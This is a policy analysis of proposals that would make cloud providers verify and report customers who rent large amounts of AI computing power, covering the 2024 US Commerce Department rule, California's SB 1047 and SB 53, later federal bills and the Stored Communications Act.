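As a securer, a provider protects its buildings and networks so that nobody steals a customer's model. Heim and colleagues thought existing measures were good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against well-funded experts such as state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, a provider stores information about who used which machines. Officials could use these records to follow trends in AI development, link an account to a real organisation, and trace who built a system that had caused harm.

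Verification takes more effort, because the provider has to check what customers say about themselves and their work. If Heron declared several small training runs but its chip activity suggested a single large one, the provider could refer the case to a regulator.

A provider acting as an enforcer can close Heron's account, or it can give Heron fewer chips or slow its work until Heron has the right approvals. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification. For example, a provider might cut off a customer because of police intelligence, and a regulator might prefer to deal with a violation another way. Heim and colleagues also call for an appeals process, which matters a good deal to a start-up if its only asset is a partly trained model.

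### Keeping records or sending reports

Heim and colleagues treat the question of when the government should see the information as separate from the four roles. In many cases, the provider would keep the records until the law required disclosure, though large training runs might be an exception.

Providers keep records as long as their business or current law requires, so the records may be gone if an investigator arrives two years after an incident. Heim and colleagues therefore want a law that makes providers retain the relevant data. They suggest that regulators could see general usage figures on request, while the detailed records stayed confidential unless an enforcement case or court proceeding required them.

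Retention protects customers better, but it is of little use for finding an unknown developer. Proactive reporting solves that problem but gives the government a collection of commercial secrets. Sastry and colleagues warn that such collections attract thieves and that leaks could help business rivals and hostile states.

Heim and colleagues mention two intermediate arrangements. Under the first, a provider would report a customer only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Under the second, the law would require the developer to notify the government before a large run, and the provider would withhold the chips until it saw proof of the notice. The second seems better because the government learns of the run from the developer itself and the provider doesn't have to disclose anything about its customer. But it relies on the provider to turn away a very large order when the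 proof is missing.

### Privacy, overreach and other countries

Heim and colleagues present their scheme as a conceptual model, not a policy ready to adopt, and say that lawmakers must weigh any reporting duty against the potential for misuse and government overreach. Their main privacy argument is that the customers are large companies, while laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation mostly protect individuals. That argument holds for records of chip-hours but applies less well to the identity checks, which would collect the home addresses and birth dates of owners and senior staff.

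A purely American scheme would also have trouble abroad. European courts have twice struck down agreements allowing personal data to flow to the United States, and foreign customers might not want an American company reporting on them to Washington. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report instead to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, which could then share some of the information.

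Customers might also move to countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues therefore consider wide international adoption essential, but they expect some governments to see light regulation as a way to attract business, as Ireland has done with low corporate taxes. One answer is to sell advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme. That would work only while the United States and its partners lead in chipmaking, and it could hurt the American chip industry.

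### From identity checks to permission

Sastry and colleagues, who published a month before Heim and colleagues, treat the cloud as one of several places where governments could control computing power. Regulators could limit how much computing power a customer uses and have providers enforce the limit, or require a developer to submit the results of a safety audit before a large deployment. Sastry and colleagues would not leave these decisions to providers, because providers earn more when they approve requests. They also discuss a system in which several parties must approve a large training run cryptographically before the chips will start it. They call this system speculative and warn that it could give enormous power to anyone with a veto.

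*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop large training runs. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Providers would have to refuse above-threshold computing to unverified users, log all access under a verified identity, and report suspicious activity. They could face penalties up to criminal prosecution.

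Al Ramiah and colleagues would refuse unverified users, and Egan and Heim would also cut off a customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks. The proposals differ more in the purpose of those checks. Under the 2023 scheme, Heron would mainly have to show who it is, although Egan and Heim thought the government could later add safety conditions. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also require it to document its project and show that it complies with safety rules, and they suggest tying access to a licence that governments could withhold from everybody during a pause. A mistake about Heron's identity would mean some paperwork and perhaps a few weeks' delay, but a regulator's mistaken judgement that its model is dangerous could end the company. A licensing scheme therefore needs much better evidence about risk than a count of operations can provide.

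*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also describes a system in which only developers under government oversight could train potentially risky frontier systems. The duties it lists include notifying the government before a frontier training run and reporting large foreign cloud jobs. Companies would have a reason to take part because their access to the newest chips could depend on it.

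*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that organisations confidentially declare the large AI clusters they own and what they use them for. This would cover companies that train on their own chips and never receive a cloud bill. Inspectors would need to check that the declarations were accurate and complete. Billing records could help them check accuracy, but would not reveal a secret data centre, which has no customers to bill.

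### Twice-yearly reports on foreign customers

The most detailed recent extension is Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which considers what would happen if the United States let foreign cloud companies buy American chips on condition that they sold no more than a set amount of computing to non-US customers. Twice a year, each provider would report the total operations it had supplied to each customer, supported by billing and utilization records. The reports would go to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

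The provider would calculate operations as described earlier and check that the customer's jobs added up to the hours on the bill. Billing records are well suited to showing each customer's total. But reporting those totals would disclose more than Egan and Heim asked for, because customers would appear in the report even if they had done nothing suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, call it relatively invasive, and suggest limiting it to heavy users in high-risk countries.

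Avellar and Grunewald want private auditors because BIS is short of staff and money, and they doubt the $450 million requested for its 2027 budget would fully solve the problem. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet. Their account covers the situation as of July 2026, before the US remote access rule of that November.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and rates billing records and other provider metadata as "currently deployable". It rates know-your-customer (KYC) checks one level lower, as "near-term". A single provider can check identities easily enough, but a customer it refuses can go to another, and no system adds up a customer's usage across providers.

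### Too intrusive or too weak

Some critics object to the whole approach. Sastry and colleagues cite the policy analyst Adam Thierer and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who worry that government oversight of computing threatens privacy, economic growth and the wide distribution of power. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers are incompatible with other regulation, including privacy rules.

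Sastry and colleagues answer that the rules would affect only computing on an industrial scale. In 2024 they estimated that renting enough computing power for a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, which they thought no university laboratory or start-up could afford. Their calculation is in fact for a run the size of GPT-4's. At the same rates, 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, which makes their argument stronger. But the argument depends on a high threshold, and the regular reviews they recommend could lower it to 10^25 operations, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

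Their other safeguards are stronger. They propose that the law limit what regulators can ask for, allow appeals to the courts and require public reports on how officials use their powers. They also hope for technology that would let a regulator check whether a computation complied with the rules without learning anything else about it.

Other critics think the scheme would miss too much. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points out that KYC suits a large customer who commits to a long job, but is much harder to apply to the many small, often automated requests sent to a finished model. Ansari also cites an argument by Alexander that capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, have made control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete. A person who downloads such a model has no need to train one. This seriously limits what KYC can prevent, though somebody had to train the open model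 first, and if they rented the chips, a provider could have identified them before the release.

The proposal would also miss small, specialised models. Egan and Heim accept that some models useful for designing chemical or biological weapons take little computing to train. They would leave these to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch them would produce more reports than anyone could use. Avellar and Grunewald concede the same about weapons development and describe checks on use as one layer of enforcement.

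Heim and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting customers who split their work among providers. They assume that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is slightly above today's largest run, a developer training the next generation in secret would have to divide the job among more than ten providers, and there may not be ten with enough chips. But Anthropic's figures for its 2026 models cast doubt on that assumption. A developer who needs only one and a half times the threshold can do half the training at one provider, then copy the files to a second and finish there, without reaching the threshold at either.

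## The US Commerce Department's reporting rule of 2024

Three months after Egan and Heim published their scheme, the US Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule, dated 29 January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. The identity checks would have applied to foreign customers of every size, whereas Egan and Heim had wanted checks on only the very largest customers, from any country.

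### Two executive orders

The identity checks came from Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the order to the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which intruders linked to Russia got into government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services. Hackers can rent a server, use it for an attack and move to another before investigators catch up, and a foreign reseller may keep no record of the hackers' identities. The department asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21, but the effort stalled when the industry objected.

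The duty to report AI training came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden placed the order under a national emergency over cyberattacks that dated from 2015. This legal basis helps explain why the rule covered only foreign customers and models that might help with cyberattacks. A separate part of Order 14110 required American developers to report their largest training runs themselves.

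### Providers, resellers and foreign customers

The rule applied to any US person offering infrastructure as a service, which the department defined as rented processing, storage, networking or similar resources on which customers can run software they choose. US resellers counted as providers, but foreign subsidiaries of US providers did not. Each US provider also had to make its foreign resellers run the same checks, and had 30 days to drop any reseller that failed to fix known problems.

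A customer counted as foreign unless it was a US citizen, a permanent resident, a company organised under American law or somebody located in the United States. The provider also had to identify a company's beneficial owners, using the same 25% test as Egan and Heim. An account fell outside the rule only if the customer and all these owners were US persons, so providers would have had to question American customers too.

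As an American company, Heron would normally have been exempt. If a foreign investor owned 30% of it, the provider would have had to verify that investor. It is unclear whether the provider would also have had to report Heron's training, because the reporting duty covered only transactions "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person".

Before opening a foreign customer's account, the provider had to collect a name, an address, the places where the customer would use the service, an email address and a telephone number. It also had to collect the means and source of payment, such as a credit card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet, and the IP addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

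Providers had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, according to the full text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024). The list covers the part of a billing record that identifies who pays, but not which machines the customer used or for how many hours. A provider could therefore have met the retention rule while deleting the figures needed for compute accounting.

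### What a provider had to report, and when

A provider had to file a report whenever it had "knowledge" that a foreign person's transaction could result in the training of a covered model. Knowledge included awareness of a high probability, and a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. In one of the department's examples of a covered transaction, a foreign company signs a contract to train a model on a US provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. A transaction could also become reportable during training if the model turned out to be more capable than planned.

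The provider had to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its US provider, which had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. This was careless drafting, because if a reseller learned of a run 40 days after the transaction, its provider would already have missed the deadline.

The table lists what the report had to contain and where a provider would probably have looked for it.

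| Contents of the report | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and ultimate owners | Identity checks |
| Means and source of payment | Billing records |
| Email, telephone, internet addresses and times of access | Account records and access logs |
| Estimated number of operations | Calculation from the order, or the customer |
| Expected start and end dates | The contract, or the customer |
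| Training practices, including the model of AI chip | The order for the chip, the customer for the rest |
| How the customer protects the trained model, and relevant security breaches in the past four years | The customer |

A provider that failed to report faced a civil penalty of up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation was a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

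### From sign-up to a government desk

Suppose the rule had taken effect. Kestrel, an invented company in Lyon, wants to rent 30,000 H100 chips from an American provider for 100 days. At $3 per chip-hour, the lease costs $216 million. Kestrel applies for an account on 1 March, giving its registered address, its bank account and the names of its two founders, who each own 40% of the company. The provider checks the French company register and the founders' passports, then opens the account.

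Kestrel signs the lease on 3 March. It has told the sales staff that it will train a general-purpose language model with about 10^26 operations. Assuming that such a model meets the department's criteria, the provider has until 18 March to report. Its compliance officer copies the founders' names from the identity file and the bank account from the billing system, and estimates the operations from the 72 million chip-hours in the lease. The officer has to ask Kestrel about its security breaches and then certify that the whole report is true, including the answers that only Kestrel can verify.

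The report goes to BIS, the department's export control bureau, whose officials can request more information and get it within 15 days. If Kestrel had rented through a reseller in Paris, the report could have arrived as late as 2 April.

Kestrel can carry on training without the official's permission. To have its account closed, the department would have to find that Kestrel had a pattern of using or supplying American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or that a significant number of people in France did. Even then, the regulation's text gave providers 180 days to act, though its preamble gave 30. If the 180 days applied, Kestrel's run would finish before the provider had to act.

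The provider would file the report before sending its first monthly invoice, so BIS would receive Kestrel's payment details and a forecast of its computing, but would see the billed hours only if it asked for them later. Providers had to correct any report that was inaccurate when filed, but this requirement did not clearly cover an honest forecast that turned out too low.

### A trigger that depended on a model's capabilities

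The example assumes the provider knows that the rule covers Kestrel's model, which is the hardest thing to determine. The rule applied to large models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Such a model had to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or have other "technical parameters of concern". A dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), is trained on broad data, and performs well at tasks that pose a serious security risk or could easily be modified to do so. To be covered, a model also had to be able to help with activities such as finding software flaws, tricking people into revealing passwords or spreading misinformation.

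From its billing records, the provider can see that Kestrel has leased 30,000 chips, but not how many parameters the model will have or what data it will be trained on. When Kestrel signs the lease, the model doesn't exist yet, and even its developers can only guess how good it will be at finding software flaws.

The department planned to publish more precise technical conditions later, which it said might include a threshold for the computing used in pretraining. Order 14110 had set 10^26 operations as a stopgap, but the proposed regulation contained no number. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and smaller cloud companies, argued that almost any model could help a criminal, for example by generating phone numbers to dial, so providers would have to report every foreign customer who worked on AI. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed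 Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* gave a similar warning. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a civil liberties group, pointed out that including misinformation would extend the rule to models that can only produce text or pictures.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also claimed that providers cannot know when customers are training an AI model. That claim is too strong, because billing data is enough to identify the few customers who could be training a frontier model. But a provider could not determine from that data what the model could do.

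BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, recommended a threshold of 10^26 operations instead. It conceded that this would catch some large jobs unrelated to AI and miss powerful smaller models. Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* also recommended a compute threshold to define "large", although the department would still have to decide which capabilities mattered. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) objected that malicious customers could stay just below any threshold. They could, but a threshold is still the better trigger for a duty that falls on cloud providers, because a provider can at least estimate operations from chip-hours, whereas it can only guess at capabilities.

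### What the department expected it to cost

The department estimated that the rule would cost industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate covers 25 core providers, while the high estimate covers 1,837 companies, including every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

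In the high-end estimate in the Federal Register (2024), carrying out and updating the identity checks accounts for 84% of the total cost. Handling reports from foreign resellers and reports about foreign customers' AI training accounts for 9%, or $15.2 million.

The department assumed that a report on a training run would take 20 minutes on average. This seems far too little, given that someone has to ask the customer about four years of security breaches. But even 200 hours of a manager's time, at the department's rate of $118 an hour, would cost $23,600, or about 0.01% of Kestrel's $216 million lease.

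The estimate for identity checks matters more because there would be so many checks. The department again allowed 20 minutes, or about $39, for each one. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cited a survey in which banks spent between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, and argued that the rule's definitions covered an industry of more than 17,000 companies. $39 looks low for verifying a foreign company and its owners, though bank reviews may be a poor guide to what a web host would do. These costs come from checking ordinary customers under Order 13984, so a rule limited to customers who rent thousands of chips would avoid nearly all of them.

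The department estimated its own staff costs at $409,200, based on two officials each spending ten hours reviewing each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. Those figures come to about $1.02 million. The department said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

### The public comments

The department received nearly 500 comments (Friedman, 2024, *BSA Submits Comments on Commerce's Rulemaking, Addresses Foreign Ownership*). Many of the industry objections were to the identity checks. Amazon Web Services called the rule ineffective and warned that it could drive customers to foreign providers (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Eleven associations, including the US Chamber of Commerce, argued in a joint letter that criminals would give false details (CCIA, 2024). They cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications,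 which had concluded in 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse.

That argument is good for hackers, who may need only a few servers for a few days, but much weaker for large training runs, because a company can hardly negotiate a lease of 30,000 chips under a false name. BSA accepted that know-your-customer rules could play an important role in AI if they focused on the most capable models. Microsoft asked for targeted checks and less data collection (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). BSA and the eleven associations wanted the department to handle AI reporting separately from the measures against hackers.

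#### Foreign customers and allied governments

ITIF predicted that law-abiding foreign companies would move to other cloud providers to keep their AI work hidden from the US government. It also expected trouble in Europe, where France already cited fears of American access to data to justify rules that shut out US providers. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans could "reinforce American dominance" by slowing AI development elsewhere.

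The associations therefore wanted to limit reports to customers from countries of concern. Feldgoise and Dohmen, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supported the identity checks but wanted to delay AI reporting until allies adopted matching rules. They argued that developers would otherwise have a reason to rent elsewhere.

Allison and Triolo wrote that officials could defend the rule as narrow, since only a handful of foreign companies could afford to train the most advanced models. Most of the important ones in allied democracies had already promised to share information about training with the US government. Allison and Triolo also saw the rule as a way to address the gap in export controls on rented chips. But the rule would be narrow only if the department set a high threshold, which it had not yet done.

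#### The conflict with the Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection concerned the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers can tell the government about their customers. CDT argued that the reports would force providers to break it. Under the act, the government normally needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain customers' names, addresses and means of payment. The exception for emergencies applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CDT also argued that the general language of an emergency powers law could not override the act's specific protections. BSA argued much the same, and the eleven associations asked the department to explain how the two laws interacted.

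CDT wanted the department to drop the reports or restrict them to providers outside the act. It noted that investigators could still use subpoenas and national security letters (demands for records in terrorism and espionage cases). But nobody would have a reason to investigate Kestrel's lease, so the department would lose its way of finding such runs.

To avoid the conflict, BSA proposed that foreign customers whose computing exceeded the threshold report directly to the US government. The provider would only check that they had done so. Allison and Triolo preferred developers to report to their own governments, which could then share selected information with one another. Both ideas resemble the advance notice that Heim and colleagues had described a month earlier, and have the same advantage for privacy. They would also spare providers from having to report facts they don't have, such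 as Kestrel's history of security breaches. Providers would still need to know when to ask a customer for proof of reporting, and chip-hours are a good enough measure for that.

A smaller dispute was about how long to keep the records. The department wanted two years so that police could still find them if they came to suspect an account later. CDT thought this was disproportionate and warned that stores of identity data would attract hackers. BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days. That seems too short for the department's purpose, since a model may not cause harm until long after its developer has closed the account.

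### After the revocation of Order 14110

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024, but none came. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy.

The revocation of Order 14110 removed the instruction behind the training reports but left Order 13984 in place, so the department could have gone ahead with the identity checks alone. Four days before the revocation, Biden had listed Order 13984 among the measures against cyberattacks in the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025). The department might also have tried to keep the training reports, because the proposal's formal list of legal authorities includes Order 13984 and omits Order 14110. That would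 have been hard to defend, since Order 13984 deals with hackers' use of rented servers and does not mention AI training.

The department appears to have finalized neither part. AGORA still listed the rule as proposed in March 2025. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an unofficial record of federal rules, showed no matching final rule in February 2026, although such a site could have missed one. There is no sign of a formal withdrawal either, so the proposal was probably still formally pending in late 2026, without legal force. The department had proposed regulations, as both orders required. When it addressed rented chips again in November 2026, it used its export control powers.

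## California's SB 1047 and the bills that followed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, while the Commerce Department was collecting comments on its rule for foreign customers. The California bill covered American customers too. It dealt mainly with companies that develop AI models, but the March version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed, already included duties for the companies that supply their computing power. Both houses passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), at the end of August.

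### The computing-cluster clause

Section 22604 applied to anyone who operated a large computing cluster for customers. The duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model". Until 2027, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The operator then needed written procedures to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, email address and telephone number;
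- record the means and source of payment, including any bank, card or account number, transaction identifier or cryptocurrency wallet;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the machines, with dates and times;
- be able to promptly shut down any machines the customer was using to train or run models.

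If a customer repeatedly used that much computing, the operator had to validate the customer's details and reassess the customer's intentions each time. The operator had to keep "appropriate records" of all this for seven years and give them to California's Attorney General on request.

The clause applied regardless of nationality, so Heron's American owners would not have exempted it. But it required less thorough checks than the federal rule. The operator didn't have to find out who owned a customer, and to avoid collecting personal information it could ask companies for corporate contact details instead of a named person's. The clause also required validation only for repeat customers, so a company that trained one enormous model and then closed its account might never have had to prove what it had said about itself.

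The list doesn't include machine types or hours. An operator would have needed both to work out whether a customer had reached the trigger, and would presumably have kept the calculation. But the Attorney General could not have been sure of getting the figures needed for compute accounting. The trigger also had no time limit. Heron's 8,192 H100s, running at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, would perform 10^26 operations in just under a year, and it is unclear from the text whether a year of mixed work counted as enough computing to train a covered model.

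#### Gaps in the definitions

The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. About 50,000 H100s reach that speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Kestrel's 30,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days, but the operator of a cluster with only 30,000 chips would apparently have had no duties. Nvidia also advertises double the speed for calculations that skip zeros, and at that speed the bill would have covered the cluster. The bill didn't specify which speed to use. Newer chips are faster, so this gap in coverage would have shrunk as operators replaced their hardware.

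The cost condition could have exempted some runs above 10^26 operations. At $3 per chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $210 million in 16-bit arithmetic, which is over the bill's $100 million threshold, but only half that in 8-bit. A developer who used 8-bit arithmetic and achieved more than 42% utilization would pay less than $100 million and fall outside the definition, and the operator could not tell from its billing records whether this had happened. As computing became cheaper, more runs above 10^26 operations would have been exempt. A state agency could have changed the operations threshold from 2027, but the dollar threshold would have risen only with inflation.

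### Records on request

The federal rule would have given Kestrel's provider 15 days to report the lease, while under SB 1047 the provider would have kept the records until the Attorney General asked for them. At least on the face of the bill, the Attorney General would not have needed a suspect or a court order to ask, but would have needed some reason to think of doing so.

This apparent weakness in finding unknown developers might not have mattered much in practice, because very few companies operate clusters of this size and an official could have written to all of them every few months. The official could then have compared their answers with the safety and security protocols that developers filed. A developer had to write a protocol and send the Attorney General a redacted copy before starting to train a covered model. If an operator had recorded that a customer intended to train such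 a model, and the Attorney General had no protocol from that customer, the official would have had reason to ask why. This cross-check required only a list of names and was probably the most valuable thing the clause offered.

SB 1047's requirement that cluster operators hand over records might have conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, an objection critics had also raised to the federal rule. The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, so the Attorney General might have needed a subpoena. The bill exempted developers' safety protocols and audit reports from California's public records law but had no matching exemption for cluster operators' records, although general exemptions might have protected some of them.

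The penalties were small. An operator faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation, about half an hour's rent for Kestrel's chips, and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a cap of $10 million for a related series. A court could also order an operator to comply, which would probably have worried a large cloud company more than the fines. The bill required operators to be able to shut a customer down but didn't specify when they should do so.

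### Arguments over the clause, and the veto

Most of the public argument over SB 1047 was about developers, particularly whether the state could sue them after a disaster. The clause on computing clusters got less attention. The California Assembly described it in a committee analysis as a set of "know your customer" requirements, and the case for it was much the same as Egan and Heim's.

Some of the industry's objections to the federal rule were weaker against SB 1047. Checking the identity of every foreign customer would have been expensive, but SB 1047 would have affected only a handful of customers, each spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The privacy objection was stronger in one respect, because the bill would have required providers to keep payment details and access logs for seven years.

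The requirement to assess a customer's intentions was the hardest part to defend, because a provider has to guess at them or take the customer's word. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* (2025) that the government can probably require providers to report objective facts, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. Requiring them to report subjective judgements is riskier constitutionally, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. SB 1047 required operators to make such a judgement and provide a record of it on request. A safer clause would have required operators to ask customers whether they planned to train a covered model and record the answer. That would have been nearly as useful to the Attorney General, since a false answer would itself be evidence.

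Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether people were using a system in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. In the veto message he made no specific complaint about the cluster clause, but his objection to size also applies to any rule based on billing records, because size is most of what a cloud provider can measure. He didn't hold to that objection very firmly, since a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, though with much lighter duties.

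### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act kept a duty for cloud providers. After the fight over SB 1047, state lawmakers turned from liability towards transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and wrote bills that would make major developers publish their safety protocols. Both laws cover developers based on what they have trained and, for the heavier duties, on their revenue, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. A company that only rents out chips is not a developer under either law.

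The computing cluster mentioned in SB 53 is CalCompute, a public cluster that the state would plan for researchers. Legislators also dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill. SB 1047 would have given California two outside checks on developers, cluster operators' records and annual audits, and SB 53 has neither. SB 53 does protect developers' employees who report certain risks or violations, so the state could learn of an undeclared model if an employee were willing to report it.

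### The federal proposals

Members of Congress had considered involving cloud providers. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that lapsed when that Congress ended, defined infrastructure-as-a-service providers in much the same terms as the Commerce Department's rule. Several of its sponsors had proposed earlier that year that companies renting out large amounts of computing should vet their customers and report heavy use. A 2025 Senate bill would only have had officials draw up proposals for monitoring the use of AI hardware and cloud computing.

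The three main federal proposals of late 2026, which are separate from the Cloud Security Act of 2026, appear to put duties on developers alone. Hashim and colleagues mention no duty for cloud providers in any of them. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent verification organisations to examine developers. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors' summary in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, all from "frontier labs".

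The original *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, relies on numbers that only the developer reports. Its definitions cover developers and verification organisations but not cloud providers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It becomes a "large" one if, over three years, it also takes in more than $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. Large developers must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it, but the audit does not check whether they counted their operations correctly.

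At $3 per chip-hour, $1 billion buys about 330 million H100-hours, more than enough for four runs of 10^26 operations. A start-up with rich investors and no revenue could do those runs and more without counting as a large developer. The July bill also let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. That looks like a mistake, because Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations.

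### Developers' counts and providers' records

Leaving cloud providers out has advantages. A developer knows the number format, utilization and purpose of each job, so its count of operations can be far more accurate than a provider's estimate from chip-hours. A duty on developers also covers companies that train on their own chips. A developer that reports its own training raises no conflict with the Stored Communications Act, and foreign customers have no new reason to fear that their cloud provider is reporting them to the authorities.

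The drawback is that the regulator has nothing independent to compare the count with. How much this matters depends on the kind of lie. Suppose Heron grows, rents 35,000 H100s for 100 days and trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If it reports 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, the cloud bill will not expose the lie, because the 84 million chip-hours on the bill would imply a utilization of 30%, which is mediocre but believable. If Heron reports 10^25, the implied utilization is about 3%, and the company will have to explain what else it was doing with $252 million worth of computing. If Heron reports nothing, the bill may be the only document outside the company that shows a run of that size was possible.

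Provider records are therefore a good way to find developers who hide their training runs, but a poor way to catch those who understate their numbers. The federal proposals would work best on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are too well known to hide. Officials would learn about an unknown company's training run only from a whistleblower, a suspicious rival or the model's release.

A regulator could recover part of the check by requiring developers to hand over their cloud invoices. An invoice is harder to falsify than an internal count because the provider has a copy. But a developer could leave an invoice out, and the regulator may never learn that another contract exists unless it can also ask providers.

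This could become a practical problem under the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious input to limit. Evaluators working inside a company could monitor the clusters it disclosed, but chips it rented elsewhere through a subsidiary would appear only in another provider's records.

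## US privacy law and the Cloud Security Act of 2026

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what American authorities can demand from cloud providers about their customers, and what providers can volunteer, so an official could not get another provider's records just by asking. When Congress passed the act, companies were already sending payroll and other data to other companies' computers for processing. Renting AI chips is fairly similar, so the act fits the modern cloud better than its age suggests.

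### Whether the act covers rented AI chips

The act applies to two kinds of service. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets people send and receive messages. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services" over a communications network. Renting out machines with AI chips easily fits the second definition. The act protects the contents of what a customer sends to such a service and whatever the service creates by processing it. That should cover Heron's training data and probably its trained model, although the act refers to "communications" and a lawyer could argue that a file of parameters isn't one.

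The requirement that a provider serve the public is harder to apply. In 1998 a federal court in Illinois held that a company's internal email system was not a public service, even though an outside contractor also used it. Heron orders its machines from a price list, so it is clearly a member of the public. A frontier developer may not be if its partner has built a data centre solely for it. In that case the act does not protect the developer's records, and the partner could volunteer them to the government or hand them over under an ordinary subpoena. The largest developers could therefore have less protection under the act than a start-up. A developer that owns its chips has no provider, so officials would have to demand the records from the developer itself.

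### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

A subpoena is a written demand for evidence that usually needs no judge's approval. Grand juries issue them in criminal cases, and some agencies can issue their own. Under the act, authorities can use a subpoena to get a fixed list of facts about a customer: name, address, the times and durations of sessions, length of service, types of service used, account numbers, temporary internet addresses, and the means and source of payment. Congress added the payment details, which include credit card and bank account numbers, in 2001.

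For other records about a customer, investigators need at least a court order. They have to give a judge specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. That is easier than showing probable cause, the standard for a search warrant.

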